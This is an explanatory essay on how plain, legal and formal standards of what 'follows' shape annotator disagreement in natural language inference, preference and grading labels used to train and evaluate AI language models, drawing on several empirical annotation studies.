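# Whose standard of what follows should ground preference and evaluation labels

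## What does it mean to say that a statement follows, and where do labels depend on it?

Companies that build AI language models train and test them on labels. A label is a recorded judgement about a piece of text, such as that one answer is better than another, that a step of reasoning is sound, or that a summary contains a claim its source doesn't support. Paid annotators produce many of these labels and other models produce the rest. Many labels depend on whether one statement follows from others. People use different tests for "follows", so an ordinary reader, a lawyer and a logician can disagree about the same sentence even when each applies their own test correctly.

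Such a test is a standard of inference, and three standards matter here. Under plain reading, an ordinary attentive reader draws the conclusions that a text makes likely or that its writer evidently meant to convey. Under legal reading, someone applying a binding text goes by its wording, its purpose and the conventions of interpretation. Under formal validity, the logician's standard, a conclusion follows only if no interpretation makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

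### One rule, three readers

Suppose an office building posts this rule: "Visitors may enter after six if they carry a badge." Does it follow that visitors without a badge may not enter after six?

A plain reader will normally accept that it does, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention badges. Linguists call this step from "if" to "only if" conditional perfection, and it depends a good deal on what question the speaker seems to be answering. In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, Evcen, Bale and Barner showed 98 people videos of a character, Mary, who presses three buttons and hears through headphones the animal sound each one plays. Someone then asks her a question, and she always replies that if you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking. The participants had to guess whether the orange button also plays a dog barking. When Mary had been asked which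 button plays a dog, 65% of the guesses were "no", which means those participants took "if" as "only if". The figure was 22% when she had been asked what the blue button does, and 29% when she had been asked a vague question about the buttons in general. The researchers dropped a few "yes" answers, and all the rest were "can't tell". In a further experiment, people drew the inference less often when Mary had tried only two of the three buttons.

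The plain reader therefore tends to answer "yes", but context can weaken that tendency. A visitor will probably take the badge rule as the complete answer if she asked the guard who can come in after six, but she has less reason to if she asked whether her badge still works in the evening. A posted rule supports the stronger reading because it seems to answer "who may enter?" and its author presumably knows the whole policy.

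A legal reader usually reaches the same conclusion by applying a canon that courts recognise, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, under which naming one thing implies the exclusion of others. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) gives the example of a statute that lists specific grounds for liability, where the canon suggests that an unlisted ground creates none. This is only a presumption, which text or context can rebut. Borel (2017), in *Interpretation of a statute*, reproduces the US Supreme Court's example of a zoo sign that invites people to see the elephant, lion, hippo and giraffe. If a temporary sign adds that the giraffe is sick, visitors reasonably assume that the other animals are well. The Court would draw such an inference only where the circumstances make it sensible to think the omission was deliberate. A lawyer applying the badge rule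 would therefore check the rest of the building's handbook before turning anyone away. The canon also seems to reflect ordinary usage to some extent. Chen (2025) tested four canons on more than 1,500 ordinary English speakers and found that this one influenced how they interpreted ambiguous text, while two others had no apparent effect.

The logician rejects the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces to Alfred Tarski the account on which an argument is valid when it has no counterexample. A building that lets everybody in until midnight is a counterexample here. Visitors with badges may enter after six, so the rule is true, but visitors without badges may enter too, so the conclusion is false. One such case is enough to make the argument invalid, even if anyone would be unlikely to post the rule there.

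The logician would agree that the conclusion strictly follows if we added that no visitor may enter after six unless a rule permits it, and that this is the only rule on the matter. An unstated premise that a reader must add before a conclusion strictly follows is called a bridging assumption. Everyday reasoning is full of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin". Nobody who knows the words would dispute this step, but many philosophers deny that it is formally valid, because it depends on what "cousin" means as well as on the form of the sentences. To make it formally valid, one has to add the premise that a mother's brother's son is a cousin.

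A bridging assumption is easy to find, because any argument becomes valid if one adds "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". The readers differ in which assumptions they will supply without being told. The plain reader takes them from common knowledge and the habits of conversation, and the lawyer also takes them from conventions about how people draft rules. The logician wants them stated explicitly.

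### Strictness is not a single scale

These standards can't be ranked from lenient to strict with the logician's as the strictest, because the logician accepts some arguments that ordinary readers reject. One example is "The door is locked, so the door is locked or the moon is cheese." This is formally valid because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is, so no interpretation makes the premise true and the conclusion false. Ordinary readers still object to it, probably because someone who asserts "A or B" normally has both possibilities in mind and doesn't know which is right. Here the speaker knows the door is locked, and the moon has nothing to do with the door.

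*Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives examples of mismatches in both directions between what readers infer and what logically follows. If a news report says that most of the passengers in a crash survived, a competent reader concludes that some died, although the report would still be true if all of them had lived. Conversely, on the usual logical definition, a contradiction implies every statement, and every statement implies that El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas. A difficult theorem also follows from its axioms, though hardly anyone who reads the axioms could see it. Korman and colleagues deny that a text entails such things in the everyday sense. Their evidence is intuition about cases rather than a survey of readers, but the intuitions are hard to dismiss.

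So some conclusions follow under both plain reading and formal validity, but each standard also allows conclusions that the other doesn't. An annotator told to "be strict" therefore still doesn't know how to label the locked-door example.

The standards also differ in how new information affects a conclusion. A formally valid conclusion still follows no matter what premises are added. But if the sentence "Visitors without a badge may enter if an employee escorts them" is added to the badge rule, the plain reader and the lawyer both drop their earlier conclusion, even though the original wording hasn't changed. Korman and colleagues show the same effect with sarcasm. On its own, "Bill is so responsible" supports the conclusion that Bill is responsible. It no longer does when the reader sees the previous sentence, which says he was late because he once again forgot his alarm.

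### The inference task and how annotators agree on it

In natural language inference (NLI), a standard task in language technology, an annotator or a model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither holds. In an example from Jayaweera and Dorr's *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), "John likes Mary" would standardly entail "John knows Mary" and contradict "John doesn't know Mary", while "John lives near Mary" is neutral about whether he knows her. Jayaweera and Dorr point out that the entailment still relies on an assumption that liking someone involves knowing them, since John might admire Mary from a distance, as people admire a celebrity. Some annotators accept small unstated assumptions like this and others refuse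 them, which raises the question of whether either group is making a mistake.

The label names don't specify what counts as following, so the task needs a definition. An early one appears in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from PASCAL, a European research network whose competition used only two labels, true and false. It says that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically consider the meaning of the hypothesis inferable from the meaning of the text. The wording that became standard is in the guidelines for the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a later round under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): a text entails a hypothesis if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*,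 compare this with the definition from formal logic, which requires the hypothesis to be true in every possible world where the premise is. They observe that their field has rarely if ever tested systems against the logical definition.

The organisers knowingly chose the plain standard in the 2005 guidelines. One text describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers noted that he could in theory have been badly wounded and died in 1994, but they kept the label "true" because the inference was very probable. The Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification* describes a second sorting of the "true" pairs, which separated the two standards that label had covered. A pair counted as Entailed if there was no reasonable world where the text was true and the hypothesis false, and as merely Implied otherwise. Hypotheses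 taken from inside a quotation were often classed as Implied, since what someone says may not be true.

"A human" is also a vague reference point. Korman and colleagues propose asking what a typical reader from a named group would be *justified* in inferring. For example, a chemist can justifiably infer from "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, but most other people can't. This definition makes the choice of readers explicit, though someone still has to decide which group to use.

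To find out whether annotators are applying a definition alike, researchers commonly report kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. If they agree on 80% of items and chance would produce 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In 2005, PASCAL reported about 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.6. The organisers removed the pairs on which the judges disagreed, then a further 13% that looked controversial. Together these made up about a third of the original examples, and removing them discarded much of the evidence about where readers disagree.

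Kappa measures how much annotators disagree but doesn't show why. In an invented set of 100 pairs, a plain reader marks 50 true, and a logician marks 30 of those 50 true and the other 70 false. Both apply their own standards without error. They agree on 80 pairs, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, and kappa is again 0.6. Two careless annotators who share one standard could produce the same kappa.

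### Where training and grading depend on the answer

NLI labels are explicitly about inference, while most labels used to train current models involve it only incidentally. The most common kind is the preference label, a judgement that one output is better than another. Suppose a user pastes in the badge rule and asks whether a visitor without a badge can come at seven. One model output is "No, visitors need a badge after six." The other is "The rule lets in visitors with badges, but it doesn't settle what happens to anyone else." An ordinary reader will probably prefer the short answer and a logician the careful one, but their labels will record only which answer they preferred, not the standard they used to judge what follows from the rule.

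Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how such labels shape a model. About 40 contractors at a time when the method was fairly new ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and each ranking broke down into pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model, a model that gives any output a numerical score, to predict which output of a pair the contractors would prefer. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, an older piece of statistics for turning pairwise contests into ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

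P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the labellers made. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring outputs, and so towards the labellers' preferences, including their view of what counts as a good inference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. Those labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, a figure that doesn't separate disagreements over inference from those over tone, length and everything else.

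Labellers in the same project also judged inference more directly. For tasks in which the output should contain only information from the user's text, they marked whether the model had made something up. By this measure GPT-3, the model the team started from, invented information in 41% of cases and the trained models in 21%. The labeller's standard of what follows determines whether "visitors need a badge after six" counts as part of the posted rule or as an invention, so a hallucination rate depends on that standard too.

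A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, not only the final answer. Its training labels resemble NLI labels, since they record whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Whoever supplies the labels has to decide how large a gap in the reasoning to accept. For example, a solution may go straight from "n is a prime greater than 2" to "n is odd". Hardly any mathematician would write out that an even number above 2 has 2 as a proper divisor, but a checker who required every premise to be stated would reject the step.

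Graders are people or models that score an output, usually against written criteria called a rubric. They need a view of what follows both when they check an output's conclusion against its evidence and when they check the output against the rubric. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to state that a badge is necessary after six, the grader has to decide whether "visitors with badges can come in after six" earns the point. Graders also have to interpret the rubric itself. Suppose the rubric says to award a mark if the answer quotes the rule, and an answer paraphrases the rule correctly without quoting it. A grader who gives no mark has read "if" as "only if" in the grading instructions, which is the same inference as in the badge example.

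## When annotators disagree about what follows, is one of them wrong?

We need evidence other than kappa to tell whether a split label contains a mistake. In one item from SNLI, a large NLI dataset whose premises are photo captions, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that a woman is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral.

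There are three possible explanations. An annotator may have made a mistake, such as misreading the caption, forgetting the instructions or clicking the wrong button. The text may be ambiguous, with annotators labelling different meanings, though that is hard to believe of this caption. Or the annotators may understand the caption in the same way but apply different standards for what it supports. A plain reader may assume that she is listening to music, because people in headphones usually are, while a stricter reader will object that she could be listening to a podcast or to nothing.

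Different evidence would support each explanation. Annotators who mislabeled an item by mistake should change the label when they look again, and random mistakes should scatter around one answer instead of clustering at a second one. Disagreement caused by ambiguity should disappear once someone rewrites the text to have only one meaning. Disagreement caused by different standards should remain after both a second look and a rewrite.

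### Splits that persist with more raters

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is just noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets. RTE2 consists mostly of newswire text with expert labels, and SNLI of captions. MNLI applies SNLI's method to letters, fiction, telephone conversations and other genres. JOCI targets common-sense inferences, and DNC targets particular linguistic phenomena, such as what a verb implies. Fifty raters judged each pair by moving a slider, which the researchers scored from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true), with 0 for a hypothesis that might or might not be true. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions light and asked raters for their best judgement. After they dropped unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each.

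If disagreement is noise around one true answer, the judgements on a pair should form a single bell curve, wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten judgements and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve. The other was a mixture,

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

where N is a bell curve, each cluster has its own centre μ and spread σ, and the weights w add up to 1. The fitting procedure chose how many clusters to use. The researchers then checked which model gave the held-back judgements a higher probability. This guards against reading too much into chance, because a cluster that was only a fluke in the first batch of judgements would tend to predict the others badly.

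Most pairs had a single cluster, but 20% had a second cluster with a weight above 0.2. Sizeable third clusters were rare. Where the mixture used extra clusters, it generally predicted the new judgements better. One of the pairs with two clusters depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and another on whether "confess that" commits the writer to the truth of what follows.

Random slips probably don't explain a second cluster that turns up again in fresh judgements. But the test can't separate ambiguity from a difference in standard, since either could produce two clusters. It may also miss some differences in standard, because if raters vary gradually in how much evidence they want, their answers will form one wide curve. The researchers also rescaled each rater's answers to a common average and spread, because people use sliders differently, and this removes any general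 tendency to be strict or lenient.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the usual categories but collected far more labels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items come from SNLI and MNLI. The rest come from αNLI, where annotators choose which of two events better explains how one situation led to another. Workers had to pass a test on easy items before they started. As they worked, the researchers mixed in items with a near-unanimous answer and blocked anyone whose accuracy on those items fell below 75%, so carelessness probably explains little of the remaining disagreement.

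The new majority differed from the official label on 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items. The SNLI and MNLI figures overstate how often this happens, because Nie and colleagues chose only items where three of the original five annotators had backed the official label. The changed items make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one. One of them is the headphones item, which 93 of the 100 new annotators labelled neutral. Its official label seems to have depended on which five people saw it first. Other items stayed split even with 100 annotators. For example, 50 accepted that someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", and 50 didn't.

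Nie and colleagues also tested the leading models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa. They were almost perfect on items where people agreed and barely better than random guessing where people agreed least. But accuracy means something different on the two groups, because when 45 people out of 100 choose one label and 50 choose another, a model that picks the first label is marked wrong.

Both studies are several years old, and their main finding that adding raters doesn't eliminate disagreement has held up. But neither study had annotators reconsider their labels, and later work that did so found many mistakes.

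### Labels that annotators take back

For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. Three were master's students in computational linguistics and the fourth was one of the researchers. They could give an item more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the labels and explanations for each item, including their own, without names.

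The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it to that item still endorsed their explanation. By this test, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several annotators and several labels per item. Errors were also common among the disputed items. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026), a later analysis, includes counts for 333 items that had received more than one label in the first round. Of these, 117 (about 35%) had at least one erroneous label.

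In about a third of the split items, at least one annotator later judged their own label to be wrong. This is the best evidence against treating all disagreement as meaningful. But most labels were kept, and the 500 items still averaged 1.5 labels each. Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that perfect agreement isn't reachable even in data without errors.

When the researchers ranked the 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen them, only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. A random pick of 100 would contain about 15, so unpopular labels are more likely to be errors, but discarding them would still remove more defensible labels than mistakes.

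It can be hard to say what counts as an error. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives cents and not dollars, then rejected that explanation in the second round. The label therefore counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

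Annotators may withdraw a label without having made a mistake. In the second round, everyone read the others' explanations, and a good argument can change how strict someone thinks they should be. The pattern of withdrawals partly fits this. Annotators failed to endorse 16% of their own explanations for entailment and 18% of those for contradiction, but only 6% of those for neutral. So they were more likely to withdraw a judgment that the text settled whether a statement was true or false. They may have been catching mistakes, or they may have become stricter. The method also misses some mistakes, because an annotator who misunderstands the task in the same way both times will endorse the same bad label.

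The number of errors also depends on whose answer is the reference. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data with two definitions of error. When an error meant a label that differed from the consensus, the odds of error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on those items. The first figure partly reflects how the researchers identified ambiguous items, which was from the pattern of labels. Even so, anyone who scores annotators against a majority vote will count many labels as mistakes even though the annotators would stand by them.

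### Texts with more than one meaning

"John and Anna are married" contradicts the claim that they are not a couple if they are married to each other, but not if each has a different spouse. The example comes from AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 premise–hypothesis pairs that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built for *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. Of these pairs, 35.2% are ambiguous. For each ambiguous pair, people with linguistic training wrote one version of the text for each meaning.

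Nine crowdworkers then labelled each ambiguous pair as it stood, and kappa was only 0.12. They split five to four between neutral and contradiction on the John and Anna pair. When they labelled the rewritten versions, kappa rose to 0.67, and all nine chose contradiction for the version with "married to each other". On average, 93.7% of the workers accepted every correct interpretation of a sentence as possible, and they were much less willing to accept a near-paraphrase that the researchers had added as a decoy. So two annotators who chose different labels may each be able to see the other's reading, but they could give only one answer on the form.

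These figures don't show how much ordinary disagreement comes from ambiguity, because Liu and colleagues set out to collect ambiguous text. They wrote or selected 142 of the examples. For the rest, they had a language model generate candidates and kept those likely to be ambiguous.

Higher agreement after rewriting also doesn't show that the original had two meanings, since explicit wording can remove disputes even when it had only one. In another AmbiEnt example, a study finds that nearly half of Americans favour gun control, and the hypothesis is that the study found half of them do. Most workers called this a contradiction. The rewritten hypotheses specify "exactly half" or "about half". Perhaps "half" has two meanings here, or perhaps it has one and readers differ in how much rounding they allow. Similarly, if someone changed "if" to "only if" in the badge rule, the plain reader and the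 logician would agree because the rewriter had added the bridging assumption to the text.

Jayaweera and Dorr try to distinguish the sources of disagreement. They argue that ambiguity in the text is the most reliable sign of a real difference in interpretation, and that clearer instructions can often fix disputes caused by a badly specified task. They acknowledge that there is no established method yet for telling these sources apart in practice.

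Annotators can disagree about whether a premise and hypothesis describe the same event, and instructions could settle that. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, which is sensible if both sentences describe one scene, since a road with a crowd beside it isn't lonely. If they describe different scenes, the right label is neutral. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, call the same-scene assumption reference determinacy. It is effectively a bridging assumption, and whole datasets rely on it.

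ChaosNLI's instructions left annotators to decide whether to assume that the two texts referred to the same thing. Chen and colleagues checked 500 of its SNLI items and 500 of its MNLI items, and judged that this was unclear in about 47% and 46% of them, respectively. Annotators could therefore often disagree about reference, but the evidence that this causes their disagreement over labels is weaker. Chen and colleagues correlated the number of votes for one label with the number for another across items, but this correlation can be the same whether annotators are unanimous on each item or divided on all of them. It seems safe to say that uncertainty about reference explains some splits, but not how many.

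### Same meaning, different verdict

Differences in standard are easiest to see when annotators explain their labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an item about an author who started with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and ideas about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the text doesn't say how plausible the hunches were. Another chose contradiction, reasoning that someone planning to write about a subject probably knows enough to have fairly realistic hunches. The annotators seem to agree on what the text means, but they disagree about whether a reader may assume that authors usually know their subject, and whether a probable inference is enough to justify the label.

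A third annotator also chose contradiction, explaining that the text never stated that the hunches were unrealistic. The first annotator gave much the same reason for choosing neutral. The third annotator may have been applying a standard on which silence counts as denial, much as the plain reader takes the badge rule's silence about visitors without badges to exclude them. Or the annotator may have misunderstood what the label means, and it's hard to tell which from the explanation.

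Such cases are a minority. Hong and colleagues sorted more than 3,300 explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, and annotators who gave the same kind of reason for an item usually gave it the same label. They more often agreed on the label but gave different kinds of reason. Some of the match between reasons and labels was inevitable, because certain reasons nearly determine the label. Someone who says that the text doesn't mention something will normally choose neutral.

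Choi found that logical words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only" explained only about 3–5% of the variation in disagreement across 3,113 ChaosNLI items. These words do change which inferences are safe. "Some dogs bark" supports "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" doesn't support "no animals bark", and a reader who just checks whether the second sentence is a vaguer version of the first will get the second case wrong. Even so, annotators were not detectably more likely to cite a logical conflict, or to make errors, when the hypothesis contained such words. All these items came from the low-agreement part of the original datasets, so the figure might differ elsewhere. Still, it suggests that annotators mostly differ over background knowledge and what a writer implies.

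Some annotators seem to be consistently stricter than others. Chew and colleagues report that in the second round of VariErr, whether an annotator accepted an explanation depended about as much on the annotator as on the item, although four annotators are too few for a precise estimate.

### When readers have more to go on

Giving annotators more context may not settle these disputes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether annotators disagree because a lone sentence leaves gaps that each of them fills differently. They showed raters either a pair of words, a pair of Wikipedia sentences that differed in those words, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence, and disagreement rose as the context grew. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters largely agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but split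 after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, which some thought ruled picnicking out. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because longer texts are more tiring to judge. They suspect that people rely on shared default meanings when they have little context, and that extra detail gives them more to interpret.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 225 SNLI items originally labeled neutral. The same five people judged each hypothesis first against a caption and later against the photo it described, giving an explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6 each time. With the photos, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the small average increase could easily be due to chance. On 27 items the annotators all switched from one unanimous label to another, so the photos sometimes settled the question. But the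 photos also showed details that the captions had left out, and annotators could disagree about those too. Neutral items are the most likely to be affected by new evidence, so the pattern may not hold for other labels.

The annotators were rarely in much doubt. Their average confidence was 5.4 on unanimous captions and still 4.7 on captions where they split three to two. That fits a difference in standards better than it fits guesswork, and it means that asking annotators how sure they are won't reliably identify the disputed items. The 13 models tested, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, matched the majority less often where people disagreed, as the older models had on ChaosNLI. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to the annotators' disagreement.

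Annotators also sometimes changed their reasons without changing their labels. For the 170 items where the amount or pattern of disagreement changed, Riedler and colleagues compared each person's explanation for the caption with their explanation for the photo, 850 pairs in all. In 157 of these pairs, the annotator kept the same label but gave a different reason.

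## Do annotators bring their own standards of strictness?

When annotators understand a text the same way but label it differently, the difference might come from the sentence, the instructions or the annotators. Some sentences may leave a gap that divides people, while others leave one that hardly anyone minds. The instructions may not specify how large a gap is acceptable. Or some annotators may be stricter than others in general, in which case the same people should give the stricter label on item after item.

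Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, looked for reasons of all three kinds. They read 450 items from ChaosNLI, and 60 MNLI items where no three of the five original annotators agreed. They identified ten sources of disagreement, and an item could have more than one.

| Class | Source | What annotators can split over |
|---|---|---|
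| Uncertain meaning | Lexical | Whether a place that holds about 40,000 people holds "many" |
| | Implicature | Whether "some" means "some but not all" |
| | Presupposition | Whether the question "What changed?" rules out "Nothing changed" |
| | Probabilistic enrichment | Whether someone who nods at a remark agrees with it |
| | Imperfection | What the writer of a fragment or a typo meant |
| Vague guidelines | Coreference | Whether two mentions of a prime minister refer to one man |
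| | Temporal reference | Whether the hypothesis is about the time before or after a product's release |
| | Interrogative hypothesis | Whether one question can follow from another |
| Annotator behaviour | Minimally added content | Whether a hypothesis still follows if it adds "said the report" |
| | High overlap | Whether a hypothesis follows because it repeats most of the premise's words |

Two people with linguistic training applied these categories and agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69). But they worked from the texts and the label counts, without explanations from the annotators, so the table lists only possible causes of disagreement. Some items with a possible cause showed little disagreement. For example, at least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label on 13% of the items with probabilistic enrichment.

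### Likely, implied or slightly more than stated

Probabilistic enrichment means drawing a conclusion that is likely but not certain. It was the most common source, and it was the only source in 29% of the first-round items where the researchers found one. In one of these items, someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it" and Sir James nods again. The hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. Of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. To accept the hypothesis, a reader has to assume that people who nod at a remark agree with it.

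This split looks like a difference in strictness, with everyone finding the conclusion likely but some annotators requiring more than that. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that it may instead reflect a probability each annotator has in mind. If everyone thought the conclusion about 63% likely and had to choose one label, they might divide in roughly that proportion even if all were equally strict. To find out, they propose asking annotators for explanations or slider ratings, but they didn't do this.

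The premise of the implicature example is that souvenir shops all over Egypt sell cheap papyrus, but the Pharaonic Village in Cairo sells some of the most authentic. The hypothesis is that the village is the only place to buy authentic papyrus. "Some" suggests "not all" without strictly meaning it, like "most" in the news report about crash survivors. A plain reader therefore concludes that other places sell authentic papyrus too and chooses contradiction, while a strict reader chooses neutral. Three of the five original annotators chose contradiction and two chose neutral.

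Minimally added content, where the hypothesis repeats the premise but adds a small detail, most directly tests how much an annotator will let pass. The strict label for these items is neutral. Yet 97 of 100 annotators accepted a hypothesis as entailed when it added "said the report" to the premise that 58% of a hospital company's beds lie empty. When a hypothesis changed "current history" to "current American history", 32 accepted it. Only 7 accepted a hypothesis that added "all year round" to the premise that visitors could hire windsurfing equipment in Tel Aviv.

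Jiang and de Marneffe think that acceptance depends on how close the addition is to the main point. A source added at the end is easy to ignore, whereas "all year round" changes the whole claim. They class this as annotator behaviour, but a range from 7 to 97 means the sentence also matters a great deal. Perhaps each person has a tolerance and accepts any addition below it, in which case the people who accepted "all year round" should also have accepted "American". Label counts can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the same people were lenient each time.

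An addition like "said the report" would count as an invention in a model's summary, but judging by the hospital item, nearly every annotator would accept it.

### Logic against common sense

In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue that many split labels come from a clash between logical and common-sense inference, not necessarily from uncertainty. They reached this view while correcting SICK, a dataset of 9,927 sentence pairs adapted from picture captions. Five crowdworkers originally labelled each pair after being given one short example per label and no detailed guidelines.

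The researchers ran every pair through five programs that search for a logical proof. They kept an original label of entailment or contradiction if at least three programs returned the same label, and kept a neutral label only if all five returned neutral. They labeled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand, which took two years.

The researchers began with one label per sentence pair and a growing list of guidelines. Some problems went away once everyone followed the same rule, such as assuming where possible that both sentences describe the same event. But no rule seemed right for whether a surfer on a "big" wave is on a "huge" one, because the answer depends on how loosely one uses words. So they allowed themselves two labels, one for strict and one for loose use of words.

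They describe the options as an ordered scale. Nonsensical inferences are at one end, such as concluding that a woman is sitting because she is walking. Strict logic is at the other end, where they expect everyone to agree. The common sense of "a person on the street" is in between, and it can vary from one person to another. For example, if a group of people is on a beach, the hypothesis that they are near the sea is logically neutral, since lakes have beaches too. By common sense, most people would label it an entailment, and labeling it a contradiction would be nonsensical.

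The logical end of this scale is slightly looser than formal validity because it allows steps that depend on what words mean, such as the one in the "cousin" example or the one from "three boys" to "three kids". The researchers also describe this end as the standard of a judge or a logician, although a judge could well side with the plain reader on the badge rule.

Three of the researchers labelled each remaining pair independently. On the logical labels, their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) was 0.635 for the hand-labelled pairs and 0.835 for the whole dataset, which includes the pairs the programs had already settled. A kappa of 0.635 is respectable for a hard task but well short of complete agreement, even though these researchers had written the guidelines. Their common-sense labels, which they had expected to vary, differed on only 15 pairs. This comparison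 is rough because they could choose to judge a pair in only one of the two ways, but it doesn't support the idea that people agree more about strict logic than about common sense.

The logical and common-sense labels differed on 307 of the 3,138 pairs, or about 10%. Many more pairs differed from their original label, 37% under logic and 35% under common sense. Most of these changed from neutral to contradiction (699 under logic and 713 under common sense). Since most of those pairs became contradictions under both standards, a clash between logic and common sense can't explain the change. A likelier reason is the rule that annotators should assume both sentences describe the same event. In one pair, a man, a woman and two girls are walking on the beach, and in the hypothesis they are sitting on it. The rule makes this a contradiction, but the crowdworkers didn't have it and may have imagined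 the group taking a break. In SICK, missing instructions seem to have caused more of the label changes than differences in strictness did.

Some of the 10% also comes more from ambiguity than from strictness. The researchers sorted 345 practice pairs by the problem each one raised, and 77 of these received two different labels. About 30 of the 77 contained an ambiguous word or sentence, such as "folding a sheet", where the sheet could be paper or bed linen.

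Models trained on the two sets of labels did learn different standards. Kalouli and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, once on the logical labels and once on the common-sense ones. They then tested it on the 149 test pairs where the two labels differ:

| RoBERTa trained on | Matches logical label | Matches common-sense label |
|---|---|---|
| Logical labels | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| Common-sense labels | 35.5% | 49.5% |

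With three labels to choose from, 50% isn't good, and the model is too old to show what current ones could learn. But each version leaned towards the standard it was trained on, even though the labels can have differed on only a small share of the training pairs. This leaning barely shows in overall accuracy. On the full test set of 4,927 pairs, the version trained on logical labels matched 87.9% of the logical labels and 87.6% of the common-sense ones.

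### Does the clash explain more than uncertainty does?

Some researchers deal with disagreement by asking annotators how likely the hypothesis is. Kalouli and colleagues object that a number such as 50% doesn't reveal which standard the annotator had in mind. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't make strictness an alternative to uncertainty, because the two can work together. Suppose an annotator chooses entailment whenever

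p ≥ t

where p is how likely the hypothesis seems, given the premise, and t is the annotator's threshold. If two people both think it 95% likely that a beach is by the sea, someone with a threshold of 90% will choose entailment and someone with a threshold of 99% will choose neutral. They are equally uncertain and differ only in strictness. If everyone were certain that the hypothesis was true, their thresholds would make no difference.

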